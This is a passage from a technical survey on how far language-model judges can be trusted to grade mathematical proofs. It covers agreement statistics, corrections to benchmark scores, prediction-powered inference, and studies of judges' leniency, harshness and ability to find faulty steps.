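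Suppose the experts also graded the 200 solutions from 0 to 7. The 60 sound ones got a 7, and the 140 unsound ones got grades from 0 to 6, with 20 at each grade. One judge, the generous one, gives every unsound solution one point too many. Another, the erratic one, matches the experts on all but three solutions, to which it gives a 7 where the experts gave 0.

| | Generous judge | Erratic judge |
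|---|---|---|
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Correlation with the experts | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Exact agreement | 30% | 98.5% |
| Average grade (experts: 4.20) | 4.90 | 4.31 |
| Solutions with full marks (experts: 60) | 80 | 63 |

The weighted kappas are the same because 140 one-point errors and three seven-point errors have almost the same total when squared (140 and 147). The generous judge has the higher correlation, even though it distorts the benchmark's results far more. Correlation compares how far each grade lies above or below that grader's own average, so adding a constant to every grade doesn't affect it. On the 140 unsound solutions alone, the generous judge has a correlation of 1 but grades none of them correctly. Comparing the judge's average grade with the experts' takes a minute and shows that the judge is too generous.

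Dorner and colleagues point out that a bias does not change the ranking if it is the same for every candidate. The generous judge's bias differs between candidates because it adds points only to unsound solutions, an average of one point each. It raises the average score of a candidate with 70% unsound solutions by 0.7 points, and that of a candidate with 10% by 0.1.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated biased judges grading groups of equal quality, and counted how often a standard significance test on their grades found a difference. The rate should have been 5%. For graded scales, it was highest when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90, and fell back to 5% only above 0.99. This is probably because random noise in the grades makes a bias harder to detect, so a more consistent judge with the same bias produces more "significant"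 differences. For pass-or-fail verdicts, a higher kappa did lower the risk, but a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false findings about 37% of the time. These rates depend on the simulated biases, so they don't measure how common the problem is in practice, but they show that "almost perfect agreement" doesn't justify treating a judge's grades as expert grades.

### Agreement and kappa for 21 judges

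The largest comparison of such statistics comes from Norman and colleagues, who ran 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgements. In all three, the judge picks the better of two responses. MT-Bench uses people's preferences between chat answers. RewardBench uses pairs in which one response is already marked as better. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) asks which response is objectively correct rather than which one people prefer, and is the closest of the three to judging reasoning.

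Kappa ranged from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench, from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench and from 0.616 to 0.898 on RewardBench. The table shows some of the judges, with their rank among the 21 in brackets.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) | 0.826 (12) |
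| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |

Llama 3.3 70B ranks 15 places lower on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, and MiniMax M2.7 ranks 12 places higher. More than half of the judges move by at least four places. Some of this is noise, because neighbouring judges on MT-Bench are less than 0.01 apart on average, while a kappa from its 2,391 comparisons has a margin of error of, by a rough calculation, about ±0.03. But Llama's fall from 0.465 to 0.283 is too large to be noise. MT-Bench also doesn't show the real progress from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, which score 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 there, but 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on JudgeBench. A model's MT-Bench result is therefore not useful for deciding whether to use it as a judge of proofs.

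The study's main finding is a gap between exact agreement and kappa. On MT-Bench, every judge's exact agreement is 34 to 41 points higher than its kappa. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, which kappa removes, but the arithmetic doesn't support that explanation.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had exact agreement of 0.849 with human graders on MT-Bench. This figure leaves out the comparisons that people called ties, so only two labels remain (first response better, second response better). If those labels are balanced, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.849 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.70. The paper instead assumes three balanced labels, including ties, and therefore chance agreement of about one third, which would give a kappa of 0.77. The reported kappa is 0.511, which would require chance agreement of 0.69. For chance agreement to be that high, one of the two labels would have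 to be correct about 81% of the time.

A likelier explanation is that kappa includes the ties while exact agreement leaves them out. Judges and people often disagree about what counts as a tie. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, including ties lowered GPT-4's agreement with people from 85% to 66%. With chance agreement of one third, 66% gives a kappa of 0.49, within the range that Norman and colleagues report. RewardBench provides a second check, since it has no ties and the better response is equally likely to come first or second. There, chance correction alone would turn Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement of 0.956 into a kappa of 0.91, and the reported kappa is 0.898.

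Reporting kappa is good advice, but "85% agreement is really 0.48" is a poor rule of thumb because much of the drop on MT-Bench comes from adding the ties, which don't exist when a judge passes or fails a proof. Balanced labels lower chance agreement, although the paper states that they raise it. In the invented example, the unequal mix of sound and unsound solutions raised chance agreement from 0.5 to 0.536.

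The study switched off or restricted built-in reasoning in the judges that have it, to keep the comparison even. Those judges would probably do better on JudgeBench with their reasoning fully on, so the figures are a poor guide to how they perform in that setting.

### What item response theory adds

If a judge gives a solution 5 points today and 4 tomorrow after a small edit to the prompt, kappa with the experts may hardly change. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, borrowed a method from educational testing to separate the effect of the prompt from the quality of the work. They gave each judge four versions of its instructions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. They then fitted this model to the grades:

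P(grade is at least k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Here θ is the underlying quality of the work, which is the same for all four prompts. Each prompt has its own α, which measures how sharply the grades respond to quality, and its own thresholds βₖ, the levels of quality needed for each grade. If quality is exactly at the threshold for a 5, the judge gives at least a 5 half the time.

The researchers run two checks before comparing the judge with human graders. *Prompt consistency* measures how much quality varies among items with the same grade, and whether that variation is similar under all four prompts. The researchers accept a coefficient of variation below 0.1. *Marginal reliability* is the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects differences between items rather than uncertainty in the estimates, and they require more than 0.7.

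A judge can pass one of these checks and fail the other. When GPT-4o mini graded the factual consistency of summaries, its reliability was good (0.88), but its coefficient of variation was 0.92, so the problem was the wording of the prompt. Gemini 2.5 had the opposite result on the same task, with a coefficient of variation of 0.07 but a reliability of only 0.55. Rewording the prompt would be a sensible fix for GPT-4o mini but probably wouldn't help Gemini 2.5. Kappa can't distinguish these cases and, unlike these two checks, requires human grades.

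A judge that passes is then compared with human graders on two measures. The first is the gap in quality between the items with the top and bottom grades, calculated separately for the judge and the humans. The second is the distance between the judge's and the humans' distributions of estimated quality. Choi and colleagues interpret similar gaps with a large distance as a sign that the judge is too lenient or too strict. This test seems doubtful when the judge's grades are off by a constant amount. The formula contains only the difference between quality (θ) and the grade thresholds (β), so lower thresholds can describe a generous judge just as well as higher quality can, and the model's prior sets average quality at about zero. Comparing average grades is simpler and safer.

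A more basic limitation is that the model estimates "quality" from the judge's own grades, so "quality" means whatever those grades have in common across the four prompts. If a judge rewards confident writing under every prompt, confident writing will count as quality and the judge will appear highly reliable. The study also covered only summaries, dialogue, chat answers and images, not proofs. For a proof benchmark, its most useful and cheapest idea is to make a few harmless edits to the prompt and check whether the grades change before paying any experts.

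### Correcting a benchmark score

Once the evaluator knows a judge's error rates, simple algebra can correct a score. A judge accepts most of the sound solutions and some of the unsound ones, so

acceptance rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (acceptance rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge from the invented example grades a new candidate on the full benchmark and accepts 50% of its answers. The estimated true rate is (0.50 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.30/0.70, or about 43%. As a check, applying the same formula to the 41% that the judge accepted in the expert-graded sample gives 30%.

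The epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges and show that the uncorrected score can be too high or too low. With these error rates, a candidate that is always wrong scores 20% and one that is always right scores 90%. The score is too high for any candidate whose true rate is below two thirds and too low for any candidate above it. A true difference of 10 points between two candidates shrinks to 7.

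The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 0.70 here, 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts sound and unsound solutions equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the inputs. The formula can also give an impossible result, such as −7% if this judge accepted only 15% of a candidate's answers. Sampling error might be the cause, but the evaluator should also suspect that the judge's error rates are different for this candidate.

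### How a correction can reverse a ranking

The formula assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for the new candidate as for the expert-graded sample. Suppose the sample was drawn from harder problems than the full benchmark, and its 140 unsound solutions came equally from two candidates, X and Y. The judge wrongly accepted 21 of X's 70 unsound solutions and 7 of Y's 70, perhaps because the gaps in X's reasoning are harder to spot. The false acceptance rate of 0.20 is then an average of 0.30 for X and 0.10 for Y. Sensitivity is 0.90 for both.

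| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| True rate on the full benchmark | 40% | 50% |
| Judge's acceptance rate | 54% | 50% |
| Corrected with the shared rate of 0.20 | 49% | 43% |
| Corrected with each candidate's own rate | 40% | 50% |

Y is better than X by 10 points, but the judge scores X 4 points higher. The shared correction divides that 4-point difference by 0.70, which increases X's false lead to almost 6 points. Only the correction that uses separate error rates for each model puts Y ahead.

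*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this in the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but with Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval from 19 to 49 points behind. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could hardly distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using separate error rates in the same formula moved the estimate close to zero, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also ranked the two models in the wrong order.

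These were weak judges, and a stronger one should have a higher J for both candidates. But Fiedler's mathematics results suggest that a shared correction can mislead even under better conditions. There the two candidates were practically tied, J was between 0.40 and 0.67, and its confidence intervals were consistent with J being the same for both candidates. The shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, with intervals that excluded a tie. Fiedler therefore rejects a shared correction when J clearly differs between candidates, but doesn't consider the lack of a clear difference enough to justify using one.

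Dorner and colleagues describe a case in which the judge reverses the candidates' ranking completely. The judge answers yes-or-no questions itself and marks a candidate right when their answers match. Every candidate is right wherever the judge is right, and also on some questions that the judge gets wrong. A candidate loses a mark for each of these extra correct answers, so the best candidate comes last. They illustrated this on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, by replacing some of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers with right ones and using GPT-4's answers as the key. Real candidates don't improve so neatly, but the example shows why blind grading is especially risky when the judge is weaker than the candidates.

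### Sampling error

Every number in the correction comes from a limited sample. From 140 unsound solutions, the false acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 27%. From 60 sound ones, sensitivity could be from 80% to 95%. Lee and colleagues combine these uncertainties with that of the benchmark score. Writing a for the acceptance rate, t for the estimated true rate, s for sensitivity and c for specificity, the variance is approximately

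[a(1 − a)/n + (1 − t)² c(1 − c)/m₀ + t² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

where n is the number of benchmark answers that the judge grades, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of unsound and sound solutions in the expert-graded sample. If the judge accepts 500 of 1,000 answers, the three terms in the square brackets are 0.00025, 0.00037 and 0.00028. Dividing their sum by 0.49 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 4.3 points. The corrected score is therefore 43%, give or take 8 points. (Lee and colleagues also make a small-sample adjustment, which moves the ends of this interval by less than a point.) An evaluator who ignored the judge's errors would report 50%, give or take 3, and that interval excludes 43% altogether.

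Having the judge grade more answers barely narrows the margin, because it shrinks only the first term. With unlimited answers, the margin would still be 7 points. More grades from experts or a better judge would help more.

It may even be better not to use the judge. If experts graded 200 randomly chosen answers from the benchmark itself, their result would have a margin of error of about 7 points, slightly smaller than the corrected judge's 8. Lee and colleagues calculated that, when sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85 for the corrected judge to have the smaller margin, even in the most favourable case of unlimited judge grades and a candidate that is right half the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between chat answers, was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough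 on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

Sound solutions are also scarce on hard benchmarks. In the study by Pandit and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 produced only 4. A judge that accepts all 4 might still have a true sensitivity as low as 50%. The evaluator can add sound solutions from other candidates, but this again assumes that the judge accepts sound solutions at the same rate for every candidate.

### Prediction-powered inference

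*Prediction-powered inference* avoids that assumption by measuring the judge's bias directly for each candidate. Experts grade a random sample of the candidate's answers, and the judge grades all of them. The estimate is then

judge's average on the answers without expert grades + average of (expert grade − judge's grade) on the sample

Suppose the 200 solutions in the first table are a random sample from one candidate's 2,000, and the judge accepts 42% of the other 1,800. On the sample, the judge's acceptance rate was 11 points too high, so the estimate of the candidate's accuracy is 42 − 11 = 31%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that such an estimate is unbiased for samples of any size.

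The gain in precision is small, though. The margin of error is 6.0 points, compared with 6.4 for the 200 expert grades alone. With a poor judge it would be larger than without one, because the judge's mistakes add noise. The usual remedy is to give the judge's information a weight λ, chosen to make the variance as small as possible:

estimate = experts' average + λ × (judge's average on the other answers − judge's average on the sample)

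A weight of 1 gives the previous estimate, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight here is about 0.55, so the estimate is 30 + 0.55 × (42 − 41), or about 30.5%, with a margin of 5.0 points. The judge accepted 42% of the other answers but 41% of the sample, so the sample was probably a little harder than average, and the estimate rises to allow for this.

A convenient way to express the benefit is the number of expert grades that would give the same precision without a judge. If experts grade m of N answers, that number is

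m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. In the example ρ² is about 0.43, so 200 expert grades do the work of 324. Arawjo recommends this method when ρ² is at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, and advises dropping the judge if ρ² is below 0.2. The invented judge, with its 83% agreement, only just qualifies.

Dorner and colleagues proved that, with pass-or-fail grades and random samples, no unbiased method can multiply the value of expert grades by more than this limit of 1/(1 − ρ²), however many answers the judge grades. They also proved that if the judge agrees with the truth less often than the candidate is right, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at best double the value of the expert grades. This is usually the case for the candidates people most want to measure, new models that are better than the available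 judges, when the grading is as hard as the task. Suppose a candidate is right 90% of the time and the invented judge keeps its error rates. The judge then agrees with the truth 89% of the time, just below the candidate's score, and can multiply the value of the expert grades by at most 1.45, compared with 1.74 for the weaker candidate.

In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the possible gain stayed below 2 except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. These judges are old, but the theorem applies to any generation of model that meets its starting condition. That condition may not hold if checking an answer is much easier than producing it, because the judge may then make far fewer mistakes than the candidate. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes, the upper limit on the gain rises from 2 to 20. A good marking scheme makes checking easier, so it can also reduce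 the number of expert grades the benchmark needs.

Prediction-powered inference also fails if the sample isn't random. In the earlier example, the judge accepted 50% of the candidate's answers. If the judge really accepts 90% of that candidate's sound solutions and 20% of its unsound ones, then 43% of the solutions are sound. But the expert-graded sample came from harder problems, where the judge's average was 11 points too high, and subtracting those 11 points gives 39%. This correction is too large because the harder problems had more unsound solutions for the judge to wrongly accept. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen formula because it stays correct when the share of sound solutions changes.

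The choice of method depends on which assumption is easier to defend. The formula assumes that the judge's error rates are the same everywhere, which the evaluator can't control. That assumption is doubtful for proofs, since Ma and colleagues found that o3 overrated proofs most on problems it couldn't solve. Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample from each candidate, which the evaluator can draw, so it is usually the better choice for a new benchmark. In Fiedler's biology case it got the order right but put Gemma about 15 points ahead instead of 5, with an interval from 6 to 24 points, so random sampling doesn't make up for a judge that inaccurate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a middle course by building the judge's true and false acceptance rates into the estimate and allowing them to differ between groups of answers.

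Arawjo's practical rules for the expert grades are easy to follow:

- Get at least 30 per candidate, chosen at random. Below 15, don't use the method.
- When comparing candidates on the same problems, have experts grade every candidate's answer to each sampled problem.
- Improve the judge's prompt on a separate set of solutions. Otherwise the prompt will fit the sample, and the correction will be too small.
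- Apply the correction even if agreement looks excellent.

If the judge matches the human graders on every solution in a small sample, the method treats it as perfect and corrects nothing. But even 30 matching verdicts out of 30 are compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary solutions per candidate to the sample, one that the judge wrongly accepts and one that it wrongly rejects, and disclosing this in the report.

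Leaderboards that keep adding candidates can use a newer version of the method. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) combines judge verdicts with human comparisons gathered over time and gives each model a range of possible ranks. For example, it certifies that a model is in the top five only if the model's whole range falls within the top five. A good judge narrows the ranges, so the leaderboard needs fewer human comparisons for the same certainty, although the human share could shrink towards zero only if the judge were perfect.

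## How closely judges match experts on proofs and other long arguments

Ranking models on a leaderboard is much easier for a judge than grading one particular proof reliably, because a leaderboard averages grades over many problems. Suppose a judge's grade for one proof is typically off by 2.5 points out of seven, too high about as often as too low. If its errors on different proofs are unrelated, they mostly cancel in an average. Over 30 problems, the typical error shrinks by a factor of √30, to about 0.46 points, which is small enough to separate a model that averages 1 point from one that averages 4. But a single proof that deserves a 3 could easily get a 1 or a 6.

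A judge's errors cancel out over many problems only if they go both ways. A judge that accepts plausible but wrong proofs will favour the candidates that write the most of them, and adding problems will not remove that bias. In *GTBench* (2026), a graph theory benchmark, a judge and human experts agreed closely on GPT-5's proofs, marking 82% and 81% correct. But the judge passed 27% of Mistral Large 3's proofs and 36% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's, while the experts passed 12% and 21%. The judge's percentages are all multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that there were only about eleven problems, so each 15-point gap amounts to fewer than two proofs.

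### Ranking by average grade

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) introduced IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 proof problems at or below IMO level, and a judge for it called ProofAutoGrader, which is Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reference solution and grading guidelines for each problem. The judge can give only four grades: 7 for a correct proof, 6 for an almost correct one, 1 for partial progress and 0 for anything else. The human experts could give any whole number from 0 to 7.

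Across 14 public models, ProofAutoGrader's average grades correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on the 30 basic problems and 0.93 on the 30 advanced ones. Such high correlations are easier to reach when models differ widely, as these did. On the advanced problems, the experts gave the best model, a version of Gemini Deep Think, 65.7% of the points and six others between 2.9% and 7.1%. The best model alone accounts for about 60% of the variance in the experts' scores. With scores this far apart, even the judge from the start of this section, with its random error of 2.5 points per proof, would reach a correlation of about 0.93. The correlation is therefore good evidence that ProofAutoGrader can tell a strong prover from a weak one, but hardly any evidence that it can rank the six weak models correctly.

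Luong and colleagues also ran the judge on 170 internal models from their work on the 2025 Olympiad, and the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87. Those models were probably closer together in ability, which lowers a correlation even if the judge is just as accurate. Evaluators who want to compare models of similar ability should therefore test the judge on such models.

### Grading one proof at a time

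For the 840 solutions by the public models, Luong and colleagues made a *confusion matrix*, a table showing how often each expert grade coincided with each grade from the judge. The judge and the experts most often disagreed over whether a solution was incorrect or partial, a one-point difference that barely affects an average. Other mistakes matter more to anyone who needs the grade of a single proof.

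In one solution, the candidate showed that A ≥ B and A ≥ C, and concluded that B ≥ C. The judge missed this obvious fallacy (7 is at least 3 and at least 5, but 3 is not at least 5). Another solution took a route that neither the reference nor the guidelines anticipated. Its key lemma was false as written because it omitted a necessary condition, that a certain segment has a fixed slope. With that condition, the proof of the lemma is immediate, and the rest of the solution was complete. The human grader gave it 6 points out of 7, but the judge marked the whole solution as wrong. Luong and colleagues report that the judge generally tends to grade too high, but also gives overly harsh grades like this one. They advise using the judge to supplement human checking, and they took all their own main results from human experts.

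A similar judge that only compared final answers with the answer key matched human verdicts on 791 of 800 solutions. So assessing the argument is the hard part, and a benchmark's accuracy figure for answer checking doesn't apply to its grading of proofs.

The paper also introduces IMO-GradingBench, a collection of 1,000 expert-graded proofs for testing judges one proof at a time. In its standard form, the judge sees no reference solution or grading guidelines. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind ProofAutoGrader, chose the right one of four categories for only 44.3% of the proofs, compared with about 25% for guessing. Its average error was 30.2% of the scale, or roughly 2 points. Of the five judges, o3 chose the right category most often, at 54.0%. Luong and colleagues attribute the contrast with 0.93 to the missing reference solution and guidelines, and to scoring each proof separately, which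 keeps errors from averaging out.

### Newer judges on the same proofs

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) gave newer judges the same kind of task, with a reference solution but without the marking schemes. A proof passed if it got at least 6 points. The experts passed 57 of the 200 sampled proofs and failed 143. The table shows each judge's agreement with the experts and the cost of grading all 200 proofs. The two columns of counts are calculated from Grayzel's published agreement and accuracy statistics.

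| Judge | Exact agreement | Cohen's kappa | Accepted, of the 57 passes | Accepted, of the 143 fails | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.72 | 52 | 20 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.66 | 45 | 16 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.68 | 53 | 25 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | 0.65 | 51 | 26 | $28.61 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 0.57 | 52 | 36 | $0.71 |

A judge that failed every proof would agree with the experts on 71.5% of them. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted nearly all the proofs that the experts passed, but also 17% of those they failed. The experts had failed 25 of the 78 proofs it accepted, almost a third. Some of these may be near misses, since a proof with 5 points counts as a fail and the judges could not give any grade between 1 and 6. Even so, the judge's acceptance is weak evidence that a particular proof is sound.

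The cheap judges did about as well as the expensive ones. GPT-OSS-120B's lead is mostly luck, because its agreement averaged 85.1% over four runs, and 200 proofs are too few to rank judges this close. Grayzel suggests that the reference solution leaves the judge less to work out, and notes that cheap judges trailed by about 10% in another study that gave no reference. The expensive judges were still somewhat better at ordering proofs by quality. Their rank correlation with the expert scores was about 0.71, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheap ones. A cheap judge with good references is therefore a reasonable choice for pass-or-fail grading, but a worse one for partial credit.

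### Competition proofs with planted errors

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) study partial credit. They took the official solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO and planted errors that the marking schemes penalise, such as a logical gap or a theorem applied where its conditions fail. This gave 48 solutions, which experts graded from 0 to 7. The 20 model judges included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5.

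Two experts agreed with each other at a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76. Given a reference and a marking scheme, the best judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with its grades averaged over 16 runs, reached 0.69. That is just below 0.70, which educational testing often treats as the minimum for automated scoring. Without the reference and marking scheme, no judge scored above 0.53.

These figures are rough because they come from 48 solutions. Treating kappa like an ordinary correlation gives a range of about 0.61 to 0.86 for the experts' 0.76 and about 0.50 to 0.81 for the best judge's 0.69. The true uncertainty is larger because several solutions answer the same problem. The average distance between grades separates experts from judges more clearly. The experts differed from each other by 0.62 points on average, while even the judges with the smallest errors differed from the expert grade by about 1.2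 points after averaging 16 runs. Comparing the kappas directly probably understates the gap between experts and judges, because kappa depends on how widely the grades are spread, and the expert figures imply a narrower spread than the judges' figures do.

Planting errors lets researchers know what is wrong with each solution and how many points it should lose. But these solutions are polished official proofs with a few faults, whereas a weak model's proof often goes wrong from the start. A faulty proof that looks good nearly everywhere is probably harder to grade, though it could be easier, since a careful judge with the reference can look for the lines that differ. Planted errors are a good test of whether a judge reads closely, but the results don't predict how the same judges would do on ordinary model-written proofs.

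### A grader that argues for every grade

Ospanov and colleagues also propose a way to improve the same model's grading. They treat the eight possible grades like slot machines with unknown payouts, a setting statisticians call a *multi-armed bandit*. The gambler has to divide a limited number of pulls between machines that have paid well and machines that are largely untried.

1. For each grade from 0 to 7, the model writes a justification, as if defending that grade.
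2. The same model, now in the role of a referee, reads one grade with its justification and rates its fairness from 1 to 5. The program rescales the rating to between 0 and 1.
3. After rating every grade once, the program picks the next one to rate again. It chooses the grade with the highest value of

   average rating + c√(2 ln t / N)

   where t is the number of the round, N is how often the referee has already rated this grade, and c sets the weight of exploration.
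4. After 16 rounds, the ratings decide which grade the proof gets.

Suppose that after eight rounds a grade of 4 has a rating of 0.75, a grade of 5 has 0.50 and the others are lower. All have the same N, so the program tries the 4 again. This time the referee gives it 0.25, and its average drops to 0.50. With c = 0.25, the value the researchers used, the 4 now scores 0.50 + 0.38 = 0.88 and the 5 scores 0.50 + 0.54 = 1.04. The program tries the 5 next because the referee has rated it only once. The program therefore spends most of its rounds on the few grades that are hard to choose between.

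The researchers compared this with 16 ordinary gradings and a majority vote, using the ProofGrader prompt. Weighted kappa rose from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.27 to 0.35 for Kimi K2.5. It stayed at 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best judge of the four. The paper's reported improvement of 26.4% is the average of the four relative gains, including the zero. The method mainly seems to reduce overly generous grading. Gemini's average grade went from 1.3 points too high to 0.3, and Kimi's from 2.2 to 0.2. Perhaps a model that has to read the case for a low grade is less likely to give a high one. The method needs a reference and a marking scheme, so it can't be used for blind grading, and 48 solutions are too few to show that the gains would hold elsewhere.

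### Too generous or too harsh

Most judges in the USAMO study graded too generously when they had the reference and the marking scheme, but several became too harsh when they had neither. The table gives averages over single runs.

| Judge | Error with both materials | Error when blind | Weighted kappa with both | Weighted kappa when blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.6 | −1.4 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
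| GPT-5 | +1.0 | −0.6 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | +1.4 | +1.6 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 mini | +1.5 | −0.1 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.9 | −0.2 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +1.9 | −1.0 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The last three judges agreed better with the experts when they were given less information. This is surprising because a marking scheme helped every judge in ProofBench. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that small judges match the solution to each line of the scheme by its wording and then award most of the points. The solutions in their study would make that mistake more likely, since each is largely a copy of the reference. The model-written proofs in ProofBench resemble the reference much less.

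Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, found the opposite error. One of three graduate assistants, one of three undergraduate assistants and a judge graded each of 30 student answers to a proof question with five linked parts, from an undergraduate course at a US university. The judge, which had the instructor's solution and the rubric, was three copies of o3-mini, two that graded and a third that picked the better grading. On the quality of the solution, the two assistants chose the same rubric item 87% of the time, while the judge agreed with the graduate assistant 67% of the time. On the last part, the assistants agreed on 28 of the 30 answers, and the judge agreed with either of them on only 10.

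When the assistants disagreed, one of them had often missed an error. The judge's disagreements with them often involved a real error that it rated as more serious than they did. It also marked students down for skipping steps the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for departing from the instructor's approach.

Both studies gave the judges a solution and a marking guide, so what the judges had to compare better explains why they erred in opposite directions than the materials do. Judging by resemblance to the reference makes a near-copy with a planted error look right and a student's own approach look wrong. ProofAutoGrader made both kinds of error. The standards also differed, since an olympiad marking scheme lists how many points to deduct for each gap, whereas the course let the grader decide whether an error was major or minor, and its assistants knew conventions that the rubric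 did not mention. The judge model may matter too, since the course study used only o3-mini and the USAMO study did not include it. Evaluators therefore can't correct a judge's scores by subtracting a fixed bias toward strictness or leniency.

Replacing the judge with a newer version can also shift the grades. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) used the RefGrader workflow with several judges and checked them on 90 human-graded proofs. Given the same proofs and marking schemes, Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 0.34 points higher on average than Gemini 3.1 Pro. It gave partial credit to work that the newer model scored at zero, but it also gave sevens less often. The newer model's grades were closer to the human grades on every measure. A leaderboard that grades last year's candidates with the old version and this year's with the new one will make this year's weak candidates look worse than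 they are relative to last year's.

### Finding the faulty step

When a judge names the step where a proof fails, a person can check that step. *ProcessBench* (2024) tests whether judges can locate mistakes that models made naturally. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) planted the mistakes instead, so that they knew the location for certain. They started with 450 model-written mathematics solutions, typically 13 steps long, in which human labellers had approved every step. A language model then rewrote one step from the middle of each solution so that it no longer followed, for instance by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". The judges were GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini, all from 2025.

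In the easier task, the judge received the steps up to and including the altered one and assessed whether that step followed. In the harder task, it received the whole solution and identified the faulty step or reported that there was none. Each judge also did both tasks on the original solutions, to measure false alarms.

| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step: fault noticed | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
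| One step: false alarms | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Whole solution: some fault reported | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Whole solution: right step named | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Whole solution: false alarms | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

The judges' detection rates are much less impressive once false alarms are counted. GPT-4.1 reported a fault in 89% of the faulty solutions, but also in 55% of the sound ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most faults in the one-step task partly because it flagged so many good steps.

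Judges are more likely to object wrongly to a longer proof, because it gives them more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly objects to 10% of sound steps and its mistakes are independent, it will object to at least one step in about three quarters of sound 13-step solutions. The measured rates are lower, so the judges do require stronger grounds to object to a step when they read a whole solution. All three judges also tended to name a step before the real fault, probably because they stopped at the first one that looked suspicious. When they reported a fault, they were within two steps of the right place 76% to 81% of the time, which is close enough to save a human checker some reading.

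o4-mini was worse at finding faults in words than faults in symbols. The altered steps it caught had a much higher share of mathematical symbols than those it missed. A changed number can visibly contradict an earlier line, but an unjustified claim after "we may assume" has no earlier line to contradict. Combinatorics proofs and legal arguments rely heavily on such sentences, so judges may catch a smaller share of the faults in them than the detection rates suggest.

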